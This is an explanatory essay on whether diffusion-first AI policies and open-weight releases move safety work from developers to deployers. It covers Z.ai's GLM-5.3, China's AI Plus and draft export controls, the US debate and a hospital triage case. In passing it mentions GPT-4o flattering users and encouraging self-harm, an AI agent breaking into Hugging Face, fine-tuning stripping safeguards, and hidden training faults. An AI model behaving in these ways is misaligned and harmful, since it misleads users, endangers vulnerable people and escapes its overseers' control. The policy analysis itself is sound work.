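# Whether diffusion-first AI strategies move safety work from training time to deployment time

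## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A diffusion-first AI strategy is a national policy that prioritizes wide adoption of AI across the economy over leading in model capability. China's AI Plus policy is the best-known example. Much of the AI adopted under such a policy runs on open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify these models because their developers publish the trained parameters (the weights), though usually not the training data or code.

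A common claim about these strategies is that they shift safety work from training to use, and so from the developer to the firms that build products on the model, the regulators of their industries, and whoever monitors for problems afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this claim about open weights in general, saying that release shifts the ability to oversee a model and reduce its risks away from the company that trained it and towards those downstream. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that chooses to give up this control by publishing open-weight models.

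### One model from data to monitoring

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, is a convenient example because the company paused before releasing it and explained why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the life of such a model into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring after release.

Safety work can begin with the data. For example, a developer can leave out virology papers, since a model trained on them may be better at helping with harmful biology. Filtering at this scale is expensive and makes mistakes, and whether a text is harmful often depends on context. Pre-training then takes weeks or months of computation on tens of thousands of chips or more, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer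 may discover a bad filter only after the run is over. The developer may then have to train again from scratch. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate, before choosing a model's size, how much more dangerous it would be without its safeguards than with them, since that gap widens as models grow.

The developer then fine-tunes the base model, training it further on new data to change its behaviour. Human raters score the model's answers, and the training rewards the ones they like. Other training teaches it to refuse criminal requests, even disguised ones. Like data filtering, this is a training-time safeguard, a protection built into the weights before release. On the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model has the same base as the earlier GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from this later training. Z.ai also writes that the model's skill at finding and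 exploiting software flaws grew faster than the company expected. By the time this hazard appeared, filtering the data would have required training a new base model.

The remaining decision is how to release the model. A developer can keep it private, offer it in an app, sell access through an API, let customers fine-tune it through that API, or publish the weights. Axios, in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening, while giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI called this the first case Wagner knew of in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Two weeks is enough time to test a model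 and adjust its refusals, but far too little to redo pre-training.

Bengio and colleagues place system integration before release, which is the correct order for a product such as ChatGPT. With open weights, other organizations do much of the integration after release. An integrator, meaning a firm or public body that builds a model into a working system, can add deployment-time safeguards such as input and output filters, limits on permissions, human approval for risky steps, and logs. A hospital that turned GLM-5.3 into a records assistant could bar it from altering a record without a clinician's consent. Z.ai could not have written that rule because it knows nothing about the hospital's records or staff.

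Monitoring is the last stage and has no fixed end. The developer of a served model can study user feedback and incidents and update the system. For the downloaded GLM-5.3, the public counter on *GLM-5.3* has shown about 410,000 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones (compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware). These figures roughly indicate how widely the model has spread, but not how people use it.

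### The actors

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, voluntary advice first issued in 2023, has the fullest list of the kinds of organisation involved. The developer, which the guidance calls the model provider, trains the model and distributes the weights. An adapter fine-tunes the model for some purpose or makes it run on other hardware. Meditron, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama adapted for medicine. A host distributes weights, runs models for others, or does both, like Hugging Face. Next come integrators, and then users, such as a finance company, someone talking to a chatbot, or a patient. The guidance also includes suppliers of chips and data, app stores, social networks, and outside evaluators.

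Regulators are outside that chain, but they can require those in it to act, so any account of where safety work goes has to include them. The roles also overlap. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model and builds it into its own fraud desk is adapter, integrator and user at once. "Deployer" is a looser term for anyone who puts a running model to use, most often an integrator.

### What a download takes away

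*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous. The developer can block particular users, limit how often users may call the model, restrict features or filter outputs, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. The proposal excludes open models, for which the paper judges such restrictions "largely unenforceable". The comparison below examines five such measures under both arrangements.

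| Lever | The developer serves the model | Someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a user | The developer closes the account | A host or integrator can shut out its own customers; nobody can shut out a person running a private copy |
| Changing a filter | One change covers every user | Each operator chooses whether to run a filter, and can switch it off |
| Repairing a flaw | One repair reaches everyone | The developer can publish a better version; older copies keep the flaw until their operators replace them |
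| Seeing misuse | The developer can inspect requests, though not what people do with the answers | The developer has public reports and download counts; an operator serving others can inspect its own traffic |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer switches it off | A host can take the files down; existing copies go on working |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served itself. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could not do this for downloaded copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless regard removing a model's files from a host as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a motivated one can look for a copy elsewhere.

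Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that frontier weights should not be public at all. They describe the loss of levers in strong terms, but add that each lever is lost "with respect to that copy". A developer that publishes weights and also runs its own API, as Z.ai does, keeps every lever over its API customers. If another company runs the downloaded model as a service, that company gains levers over its own customers, and Partnership on AI expects it to use them. Control can fairly be said to have moved to that company, but not to someone running a copy on a private machine, because the only person who could use the levers there is the person they were meant to restrain.

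A developer's evaluation also covers only one set of weights, so its results may not hold for modified copies of the model. People who adapt the model often publish these copies, called derivatives, and Toh and Jain observe that no mechanism requires anyone to evaluate them before use. Because fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour, a derivative may fail safety tests that the original passed.

A provider that serves a model through an API has controls over how it is used, but they may not always work. A user can break a harmful task into steps that each seem innocent, and Tse and colleagues concede that a provider has a narrow view of what happens downstream of its API.

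### Alignment, accidents and misuse

"Safety work" includes both alignment, which means making the model itself pursue what was intended, and other efforts to prevent harm. Those efforts include filters and access rules, but also measures that leave the model untouched, such as patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. GPT-4o's flattery was an alignment failure of a kind that Bengio and colleagues trace to training on human approval, and OpenAI addressed it with a deployment measure. By contrast, when GLM-5.3 finds a flaw in a program at a user's request, it does what the user intended, and whether harm follows depends on the user.

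A deployer can limit the damage an unreliable model does by cutting its permissions, but this doesn't make the model any better aligned. Harm prevention could therefore shift towards deployment while alignment stayed largely with developers, although anyone adapting an open-weight model can attempt alignment training on their own copy. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control (AI systems escaping human direction) out of their list of risks specific to open weights because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse.

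The distinction between accidents and misuse matters a great deal for deployment-time safeguards. In an accident, nobody wants the harm. Someone adapting a model may fine-tune it on harmless data and weaken its refusals without noticing, or many products may inherit the same defect from one base model. The deployer then has good reason to install a guard model, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Misuse is deliberate. A customer who tries to misuse an integrator's chatbot has to get past the integrator's filter, but a person who runs the model and intends harm can delete the filter.

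Very large models are somewhat harder to misuse. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can afford to run and modify them. But one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for people with far less skill.

### Adoption and openness as separate causes

Diffusion-first strategies could add to safety work at deployment for two reasons, and it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

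Wide adoption creates more deployments, each with its own data, permissions and users, and somebody has to check that the model behaves acceptably in each one. This is true whether or not the weights are public. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more in February 2026, and a product like ChatGPT reaches its users through an interface that its developer controls. A country could put a model served this way into every school and clinic, which would create a great deal of work for those institutions while the developer kept all its means of controlling the model.

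Openness removes some of the developer's means of control over a model, even if few people adopt it. If a university publishes the weights of a capable model and thirty research groups download them, deployment has barely grown, but the university can no longer withdraw the model. A single copy obtained by a malicious user may be enough for serious misuse.

In practice, wider adoption and loss of control tend to come together. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open weights: broader access, easier customisation, local use, the inability to recall a model and the inability to monitor its use. The first three encourage adoption, while the last two reduce control. The combination also means that when many products rely on a few downloaded base models, a single flaw can appear in all of them, and a fix spreads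 only as fast as operators choose to install it.

Distinguishing the causes helps in choosing remedies. A hospital would still have to check its records assistant if developers stopped releasing model weights, and slowing adoption in hospitals would not affect a copy of a model that is already circulating and whose safeguards have been removed.

### Duty, control and effort

The word "moves" can refer to a change in who is obliged to act on safety (duty), who is able to (control), or who does so (effort). Tse and colleagues write in one passage that open weights shift the burden of risk management downstream to users and communities, and in another that the burden of mitigation moves upstream to pre-training and outward to the broader ecosystem. These statements are compatible if a developer that is about to lose control puts in more effort beforehand, while others take on tasks it can no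 longer perform. As for duty, the framework leaves open who bears responsibility when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends.

Any one of duty, control and effort can be present where another is missing. Partnership on AI asks developers to adopt policies for decommissioning their models, but acknowledges that after an open release they cannot decommission the systems others have built, so their duty extends further than their control. It also asks adapters and integrators for safety measures suited to each use, and warns that small organisations may find these hard to afford. Such a firm has both the duty and the control, but may still not make the effort. A developer can also continue its effort after losing control. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines, accepts that release is irreversible and commits the company to supporting defenders in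 the ecosystem its models enter.

People give four answers about where the safety work goes. Some say it moves to deployers, who know the setting and control the running system. Others say it moves back before release, because a downloaded copy has only the protections the developer built into it. A third group expects it to fall to society at large, which would have to prevent, withstand and recover from harm whichever model was used. A fourth says it goes undone, because the developer can no longer do it and nobody downstream takes it up.

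## What diffusion-first strategies ask for and which models they spread

The best-known argument for putting adoption first comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which nearly every industry can use. According to the IMF's review of the book, *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), its central claim is that countries rise more by spreading such a technology across many sectors than by dominating a few leading industries.

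Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country gets ahead by being first in a few new industries, such as chemicals or semiconductors, and keeping its lead. Ding says the benefits of a general-purpose technology take decades to arrive and are spread across many industries, so an early monopoly on invention is worth less than it looks. In an interview with ITIF (2024), a technology-policy think tank, Ding said the real contest is to get advances from a country's top firms and universities into small businesses in places like Iowa.

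The book tests the two theories against three industrial revolutions. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another. In the third, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States computerised more of its economy and stayed ahead. Ding attributes such differences largely to how countries train people. Speaking to Wang in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding stressed education and training institutions that widen the pool of people able to use a new technology.

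Ding limits the claim to general-purpose technologies, and told The Wire China that for something like a new drug, the innovation itself may matter most. Three cases are also weak evidence for a general rule. They concern economic growth over decades, so they don't show whether models should be open or how safe they need to be. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding called China "very much a fast follower" in AI.

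Still, the theory matters for safety work. If growth depends on small firms adopting AI, many of the people who build it into products, set its permissions and read its logs will be ordinary engineers at firms with no AI researchers.

### AI Plus and its manufacturing programme

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued the AI Plus policy in August 2025 as a set of "Opinions", a kind of document that sets goals for ministries and local governments to carry out. Its six fields are science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

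The State Council's headline targets are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and intelligent agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and wearables, while agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The targets are easy to misread as the share of companies using AI, but the Opinions give no denominator, so the percentages could refer to people, firms or devices. China could get a good part of the way to 90% as people replace their phones, which would create much less safety work than putting agents into hospitals and tax offices.

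AI Plus is diffusion-first because most of the document is about where to use AI, and its numerical targets measure uptake. The policy also supports frontier development. Clause 7 supports basic research and new model architectures, and clause 9 calls for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters.

In clause 11, on open source, the State Council calls for communities that share models, tools and datasets, and for projects with international influence. It encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credit and academics' professional recognition. Elsewhere it calls AI an international public good and promises to help Global South countries build their own capabilities. But clause 11 does not require any company to publish its weights, and a closed model counts towards the adoption targets as much as an open one. A Chinese factory could therefore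 meet its part of the plan with a model that the developer serves and controls.

Clause 14 is the most relevant to whether safety work happens at training or deployment. It first calls for security capabilities for "model algorithms, data resources, infrastructure, and application systems". It lists opaque models, hallucinations (confident false statements) and algorithmic bias as risks to prevent, and calls for assessment in advance as well as monitoring. It then calls for systems for risk warning and emergency response. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the clause is broader than either English word would suggest.

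The clause in AI Plus that asks for monitoring and emergency response also asks for work on the models themselves, so it only partly supports the view that the policy moves safety work to deployment. Clause 10 is in some tension with both requests because it calls for "fault tolerance" in trials of new applications. The State Council wants people to try things that may fail, and it leaves officials to decide how much failure is acceptable in a clinic or on a power grid.

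*Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows what the policy could look like in one sector. Its goals for 2027 include deep use of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing, specialised models for every industry, 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 typical applications. It also calls for service firms that "understand AI and know industry". These integrators would connect a few base models to a very large number of factories. If the 1,000 agents run on three to five base models, hundreds of them could share one defect.

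The programme lists a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem and better safety and security governance as goals in the same sentence. Its overall requirements set numerical targets for agents, datasets and model enterprises, but not for safety.

### Why China's version runs on open weights

Brookings attributes China's focus on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI partly to limited chips and capital, and partly to Beijing's own priorities. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of American computing power. It also puts AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for the four biggest American technology companies and at under $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents.

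Publishing weights eases that shortage because developers elsewhere improve the model at their own expense and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to it directly. Another argument for publishing is security, since a ministry or bank that holds the weights can run the model offline on confidential data, and no supplier can cut off its access.

Companies have their own motives for releasing open models. Li Zixuan of Z.ai, whose flagship model was closed in 2024, said the success of DeepSeek's open R1 changed the minds of Z.ai's leaders. Li added that American customers "just don't accept your API" when the seller is Chinese. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has switched between open and closed releases. So openness in China is partly a business decision, which a company could reverse without any change in national policy.

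The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 has more in common with AI Plus than is usually assumed. It identifies slow adoption, especially in large established organisations, as a bottleneck, and it asks the federal government to create a supportive environment for open models while letting developers decide whether to release them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that Washington sees geostrategic value in advanced open-weight models. The plan is still a frontier strategy with a large diffusion programme, because its overriding aim is American technological dominance, which it treats as including both leadership at the frontier and worldwide use of American systems.

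### What adopting countries choose

Most countries can't lead at the frontier, so they have to choose whose models to use. That choice became more urgent in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models (RANE, 2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says the department acted because of the models' hacking ability and had lifted the controls by early July.

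The legal publication Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download and run it. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme had already built one on Qwen, according to Cheung and Wang. Each of these models appeals to governments because they can keep running a copy they hold, whatever the US or Chinese government later decides.

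African developers have a further reason to want weights they can modify. Commercial models serve the largest languages first, so developers who need smaller languages have to train models for them. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built its Sunflower models for Ugandan languages on Qwen 3. Cheung and Wang say Chinese open models are spreading quickly across Africa and Latin America. A developer in Kampala can fine-tune the model and choose its filters, but cannot change Qwen's original training and has a fraction of Alibaba's budget for testing the model's outputs.

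Whether this counts as independence is disputed. A second Lawfare article compares open weights with the subsidised Chinese equipment on which Ethiopia built its telephone network. Ethiopia then needed years, and a rival supplier that was also Chinese, to regain a position in a network it now depended on. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese legal scholar quoted by Cheung and Wang, sees such influence as a benefit for China and expects countries that take the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them.

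The comparison with telecoms is only partly right. A network operator needs spare parts and maintenance, but downloaded weights keep working without the supplier. Adopters still depend on the supplier for the next model, including any fix for a safety flaw in the current one.

### How much use the figures show

Cheung and Wang report that Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads for the first time in 2025. But download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Some downloaders never run the model, and an automated system may fetch the same files every day. A hosting company, on the other hand, may download a model once and serve it to a million people.

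Qwen also has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, making it the largest model family on the platform. The figure counts modified versions, which Alibaba's own testing did not cover. Many may be compressed copies or abandoned experiments rather than working products.

Token counts come closer to measuring use. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, counts the tokens (fragments of text) each model handles. In its study of traffic in the year to November 2025, Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of tokens in an average week and nearly 30% in their best weeks. Those shares are now a year old, and the market changes quickly. They also cover only OpenRouter's customers, who are mostly developers comparing models, and leave out anyone running a model on their own machines.

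Routed-token counts include only use that passes through a host, so they understate total use and miss private copies, where control is weakest. Those copies appear only in download counts.

No comparable count of deployments shows how many hospitals, ministries or factories run a Chinese open-weight model, for which tasks, and with what safeguards. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, urge policymakers to base their decisions on a detailed understanding of real-world deployment. Without that understanding, the claim that safety work has moved to deployers is hard to check, because nobody can list the deployers.

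### How firmly China favours openness

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who took this as a decision to keep releasing weights whatever the risk. He points out that the second of Xi's four themes was security and controllability and that the speech ended with a call to guard against loss of control. Xi also asked for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). This wording is close to that of clause 14, so Xi was largely restating existing policy on both openness and safety.

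Ten days before the speech, Reuters had reported that China's commerce ministry was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. According to The Wire China, the most restrictive option under discussion is a ban on public release. Chinese legal scholars were meanwhile proposing tiered controls. Under a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May, developers would register basic open-source technology with regulators, submit frontier technology to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep the most sensitive technology closed. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to eventually adopt a similar system.

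Webster offers several reasons why officials had not acted sooner. They are probably confident that existing surveillance would catch dissidents who tried to use a downloaded model to organise. The leading Chinese open models were about six months behind the best American ones, by the usual Silicon Valley estimate. Officials could therefore expect a dangerous capability to cause trouble in the United States first, leaving them time to stop the next Chinese release.

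This reasoning depends on how far the follower trails. A six-month gap gives some warning, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on a front-end coding leaderboard from Anthropic's Fable 5 within a day of its release in July. A lead on one coding leaderboard is narrow evidence, and a joint US–UK assessment that Webster cites rated the top Chinese models well behind in offensive cyber capability. Still, the warning time will vary by capability, and officials can't count on six months for all of them. Webster also doubts that a scare over biological weapons would necessarily end open releases. Beijing might instead require developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse, which would increase safety work before release.

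### The October draft

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies in the meantime.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, reports that the restrictions would cover a large model that meets any one of three criteria: its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten for capability. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max meet the size criterion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller, at 1.6 trillion parameters, but ranks in the top ten. Under separate rules, the ministries would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those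 trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

Under these tests, the draft would cover the best Chinese open-weight models if it had no exemptions. The controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source release. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text from the state broadcaster, the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences for new releases, granted more or less on filing. Access through an API, website or app needs no export licence.

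The first publication of a model above the thresholds would thus count as an export that needs permission, which the ministry says it will readily give. Anyone could then pass copies on, so the permission requirement applies at the last moment when the state could still stop a release. As described, however, it isn't a safety test. A model's size and ranking are poor guides to whether its refusals hold up, and an automatic licence involves no examination of the model.

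The ministry does give safety reasons for other parts of the draft, which would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson did not address general-purpose models that are very good at finding vulnerabilities, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which RANE described as almost as proficient at this as Anthropic's Mythos. How officials treat such models will matter more to open-weight developers than the parameter count.

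Opinions differ on how much the draft changes. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests that Chinese developers could keep expanding abroad under closer oversight from Beijing. Catherine Thorbecke's commentary in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is still letting open models out while making clear that it can stop them. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw signs that Beijing may be moving away from its long embrace of openness. An account linked to the state broadcaster said within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights, which favours Thorbecke's reading for now. Even so, openness is weaker when it needs a licence, and that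 should matter to countries building on Chinese models.

### The American dispute

The argument in Washington has focused on Chinese models. Cheung and Wang note that by July, officials and commentators were discussing banning open-weight models by country of origin or labeling their origin. NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). It compares open weights to the open-source software that now runs much of the internet and many US military systems. OpenAI signed a few days later, according to CEPA.

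The case for restriction rests partly on the weak safeguards of some open models. An article in Just Security (2026) cites tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This is evidence that some Chinese developers have put less effort into refusals, but it doesn't by itself count against openness, because a developer could publish weights with much stronger refusals. How long those refusals would last once other people could modify the weights is a separate question.

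Anthropic says it worries about authoritarian governments using powerful AI for military superiority or repression, and that whether the models have open weights is "irrelevant" to that worry. It suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. On the other side, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure, and that domestic rules penalising them would let other countries take the lead in open models. Both positions concern national power at least as much as the effects of a hospital or a scammer modifying a downloaded model.

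### Who the texts expect to do the safety work

The State Council lists a lot of safety work in clause 14 but assigns very little of it. It calls for "government guidance and industry self-discipline" without distinguishing the company that trains a model from the one that installs it. In clause 13, it calls for improvements to the existing system of security assessment and filing, which is a task for regulators. Judging by these clauses, AI Plus creates more safety work at deployment by increasing the number of deployments, but it does not excuse developers from any safety work.

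The US plan is more specific about the government's role. It assigns CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks and calls for federal agencies to prepare for AI incidents. Developers still decide whether to release weights, and the plan attaches no general safety duty to that decision.

The only firm duty in China's draft export rules falls on the exporter, who must judge whether the rules cover a technology and register it before the transfer. The exporter of a new open-weight model will usually be its developer, who must do this before publishing the model. In this case, a strategy that spreads models widely has created an obligation before release, but it concerns permission to export rather than how the model behaves.

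None of these documents specifies what a factory or clinic should check before it starts using a model. Narrower texts, such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 and India's AI governance guidelines, address how duties are divided among those who build and use AI.

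## The view that safety work moves to those who deploy the model

Some people think a clinic should check its own AI system, together with the firm that built the system. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this kind of view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They think a developer can no more build a model that is impossible to misuse than a computer that is useless for harmful purposes. Their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), extends the argument to accidents and to models that act against their users' intent. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, applies similar reasoning to open weights in *Responsibility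 follows control* (2026).

### Context, access and control

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email may warn someone about a project deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The text looks like ordinary office mail, and the malicious part is the attachment, which is never given to the model. A developer could prevent this only by training the model to refuse to write emails, which would also stop people from using it for marketing. Similarly, nothing in a request to explain a poem shows whether it is someone's homework.

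*AI as Normal Technology* describes a longer attack, in which someone finds targets on social media, writes to them, and logs in with the passwords they give away. It says none of these tasks is inherently malicious. That is hard to accept of logging in with stolen passwords, but it is true of the others, and only the attacker's own code connects the tasks. The essay rejects the idea that developers should give the model more information about its users to help it judge their intent. It argues that this would break the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires, and that attackers could steal the extra data.

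An incident in July 2026 supports the point about context. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack logs with leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that such guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

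The provider of a served model can get some context by looking back over hundreds of requests from the same account. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building the right judgement into the model, and they call it a notable potential advantage of closed models.

The argument from access is that a model can only produce outputs, and other people decide what those outputs can do. In Buytaert's example, a coding agent writes a database command. Whether the command runs depends on the permissions that people have set on the agent, the computer, the network and the database. Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, made the same point to Scientific American in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026). "Safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model," Ghosh said, citing agents' permissions and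 sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives an extreme case, a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however clever the model inside it is.

Buytaert then argues that responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the choices that led to it. The Drupal project is responsible for handling security flaws in its code and telling site owners to upgrade, but not for a fraudulent website that someone builds with that code. Buytaert would regulate AI as governments regulate driving, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

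None of these writers puts all the work on deployers. Buytaert holds developers responsible for testing and release, and hosts responsible for showing where a model came from and whether its files are intact. Narayanan and Kapoor give "deployers and developers" the primary responsibility for accidents. They place defences against misuse "downstream" of the model, but these are often email scanners and browser warnings, which someone other than the deployer runs. Their argument against relying on the model therefore supports defences run by others as well as by deployers.

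### A hospital that sorts patient messages

In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) trained models to put the most urgent patient messages at the top of a doctor's inbox. The models compare two messages at a time, judge which is more urgent, and rank each message by how often it wins. The researchers avoided fixed labels such as "urgent" partly because clinicians and organisations disagree about what the word covers. Rural and urban clinicians may differ, for instance, so a developer can't settle the definition in advance.

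The hospital has good reasons to adapt an open-weight model. Fine-tuning raised the sorting scores of models with 8 billion parameters by 15 or 16 points, depending on the method. Running the model locally also keeps patients' records in the building. Gatto and colleagues used GPT-5 to label public messages, but they ran an open-weight OpenAI model on a secure server to label real patients' messages. The hospital doesn't necessarily give up much accuracy, either. In *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, an open-weight Qwen model and GPT-5.1 each got about 70% of cases right.

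The hospital then sets the system's permissions. It could allow the system only to read messages and records and reorder the inbox, so that it could not send a patient bad advice or change a prescription. The system could still put a message about chest pain at the bottom of the list, so the hospital also has to test how well the model sorts messages.

Local testing matters because patients don't write the way test authors expect. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested triage tools on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The tools included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three physicians reviewed every message, and 8.2% of the messages received a final label of hazard. About 59% of the real messages contained colloquialisms, compared with 20%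 of the scenarios scripted by physicians.

No tool met the researchers' standard for working without a physician, which was to catch at least 80% of hazards and correctly pass at least 80% of harmless messages. The best-balanced single tool managed about 59% on each. A workflow in which clinicians reviewed flagged messages caught 94% of hazards, but it flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages for review. The patients all belonged to one care network and visited emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid nationally. A hospital with different patients, or with a model it had fine-tuned itself, could get quite different results and would have to run its own test to find out.

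Some risks in this example are visible only from inside the hospital:

- The model may rank urgent messages too low because of how local patients describe their symptoms.
- If the hospital trains the model on its clinicians' past replies, as Gatto and colleagues did with some of their data, the model may learn those clinicians' mistakes.
- Fine-tuning, even on harmless data, may have weakened the safety training in the hospital's copy.
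- Someone in the IT department may have given the system more access than sorting requires.
- Doctors may come to trust the order and stop reading to the end of the list.

Other risks are visible only to the developer, unless it publishes its data and training records:

- The training data may contain errors or biases, including some copied from another model's outputs.
- Medical test questions may have leaked into the training data and inflated the model's published scores.
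- Someone may have tampered with the data, or a change late in training may have introduced a fault that ordinary tests don't trigger.

The case for having deployers do the safety work is very strong for everything on the hospital's list. Z.ai or Alibaba could spend ten times as much on testing before release and still not learn how patients in rural Ohio describe a heart attack.

### When the deployer is the danger

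The argument works for the hospital because the hospital wants its system to be safe. A scammer who downloads the same model is also a deployer. The scammer sets the model's permissions and knows what the emails are for, but will not use that control or knowledge to protect the victims.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society should build defences where attacks arrive. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add two objections to restricting models. Restrictions burden companies that make a general tool, not the people who misuse it. They also delay misuse only briefly, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The essay allows that restricting access may help in the short run, and a few months could matter a great deal to a hospital that has software to patch. If they are right, though, the work of stopping the scammer falls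 to email providers and banks, which supports society-wide defences rather than reliance on deployers.

Buytaert writes that the release of a model that made catastrophic harm much easier could be "the last moment anyone had meaningful control". Buytaert would let a government block a release if there were clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger. Fraud and ordinary abuse would not qualify. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had passed this threshold, but thought one eventually would.

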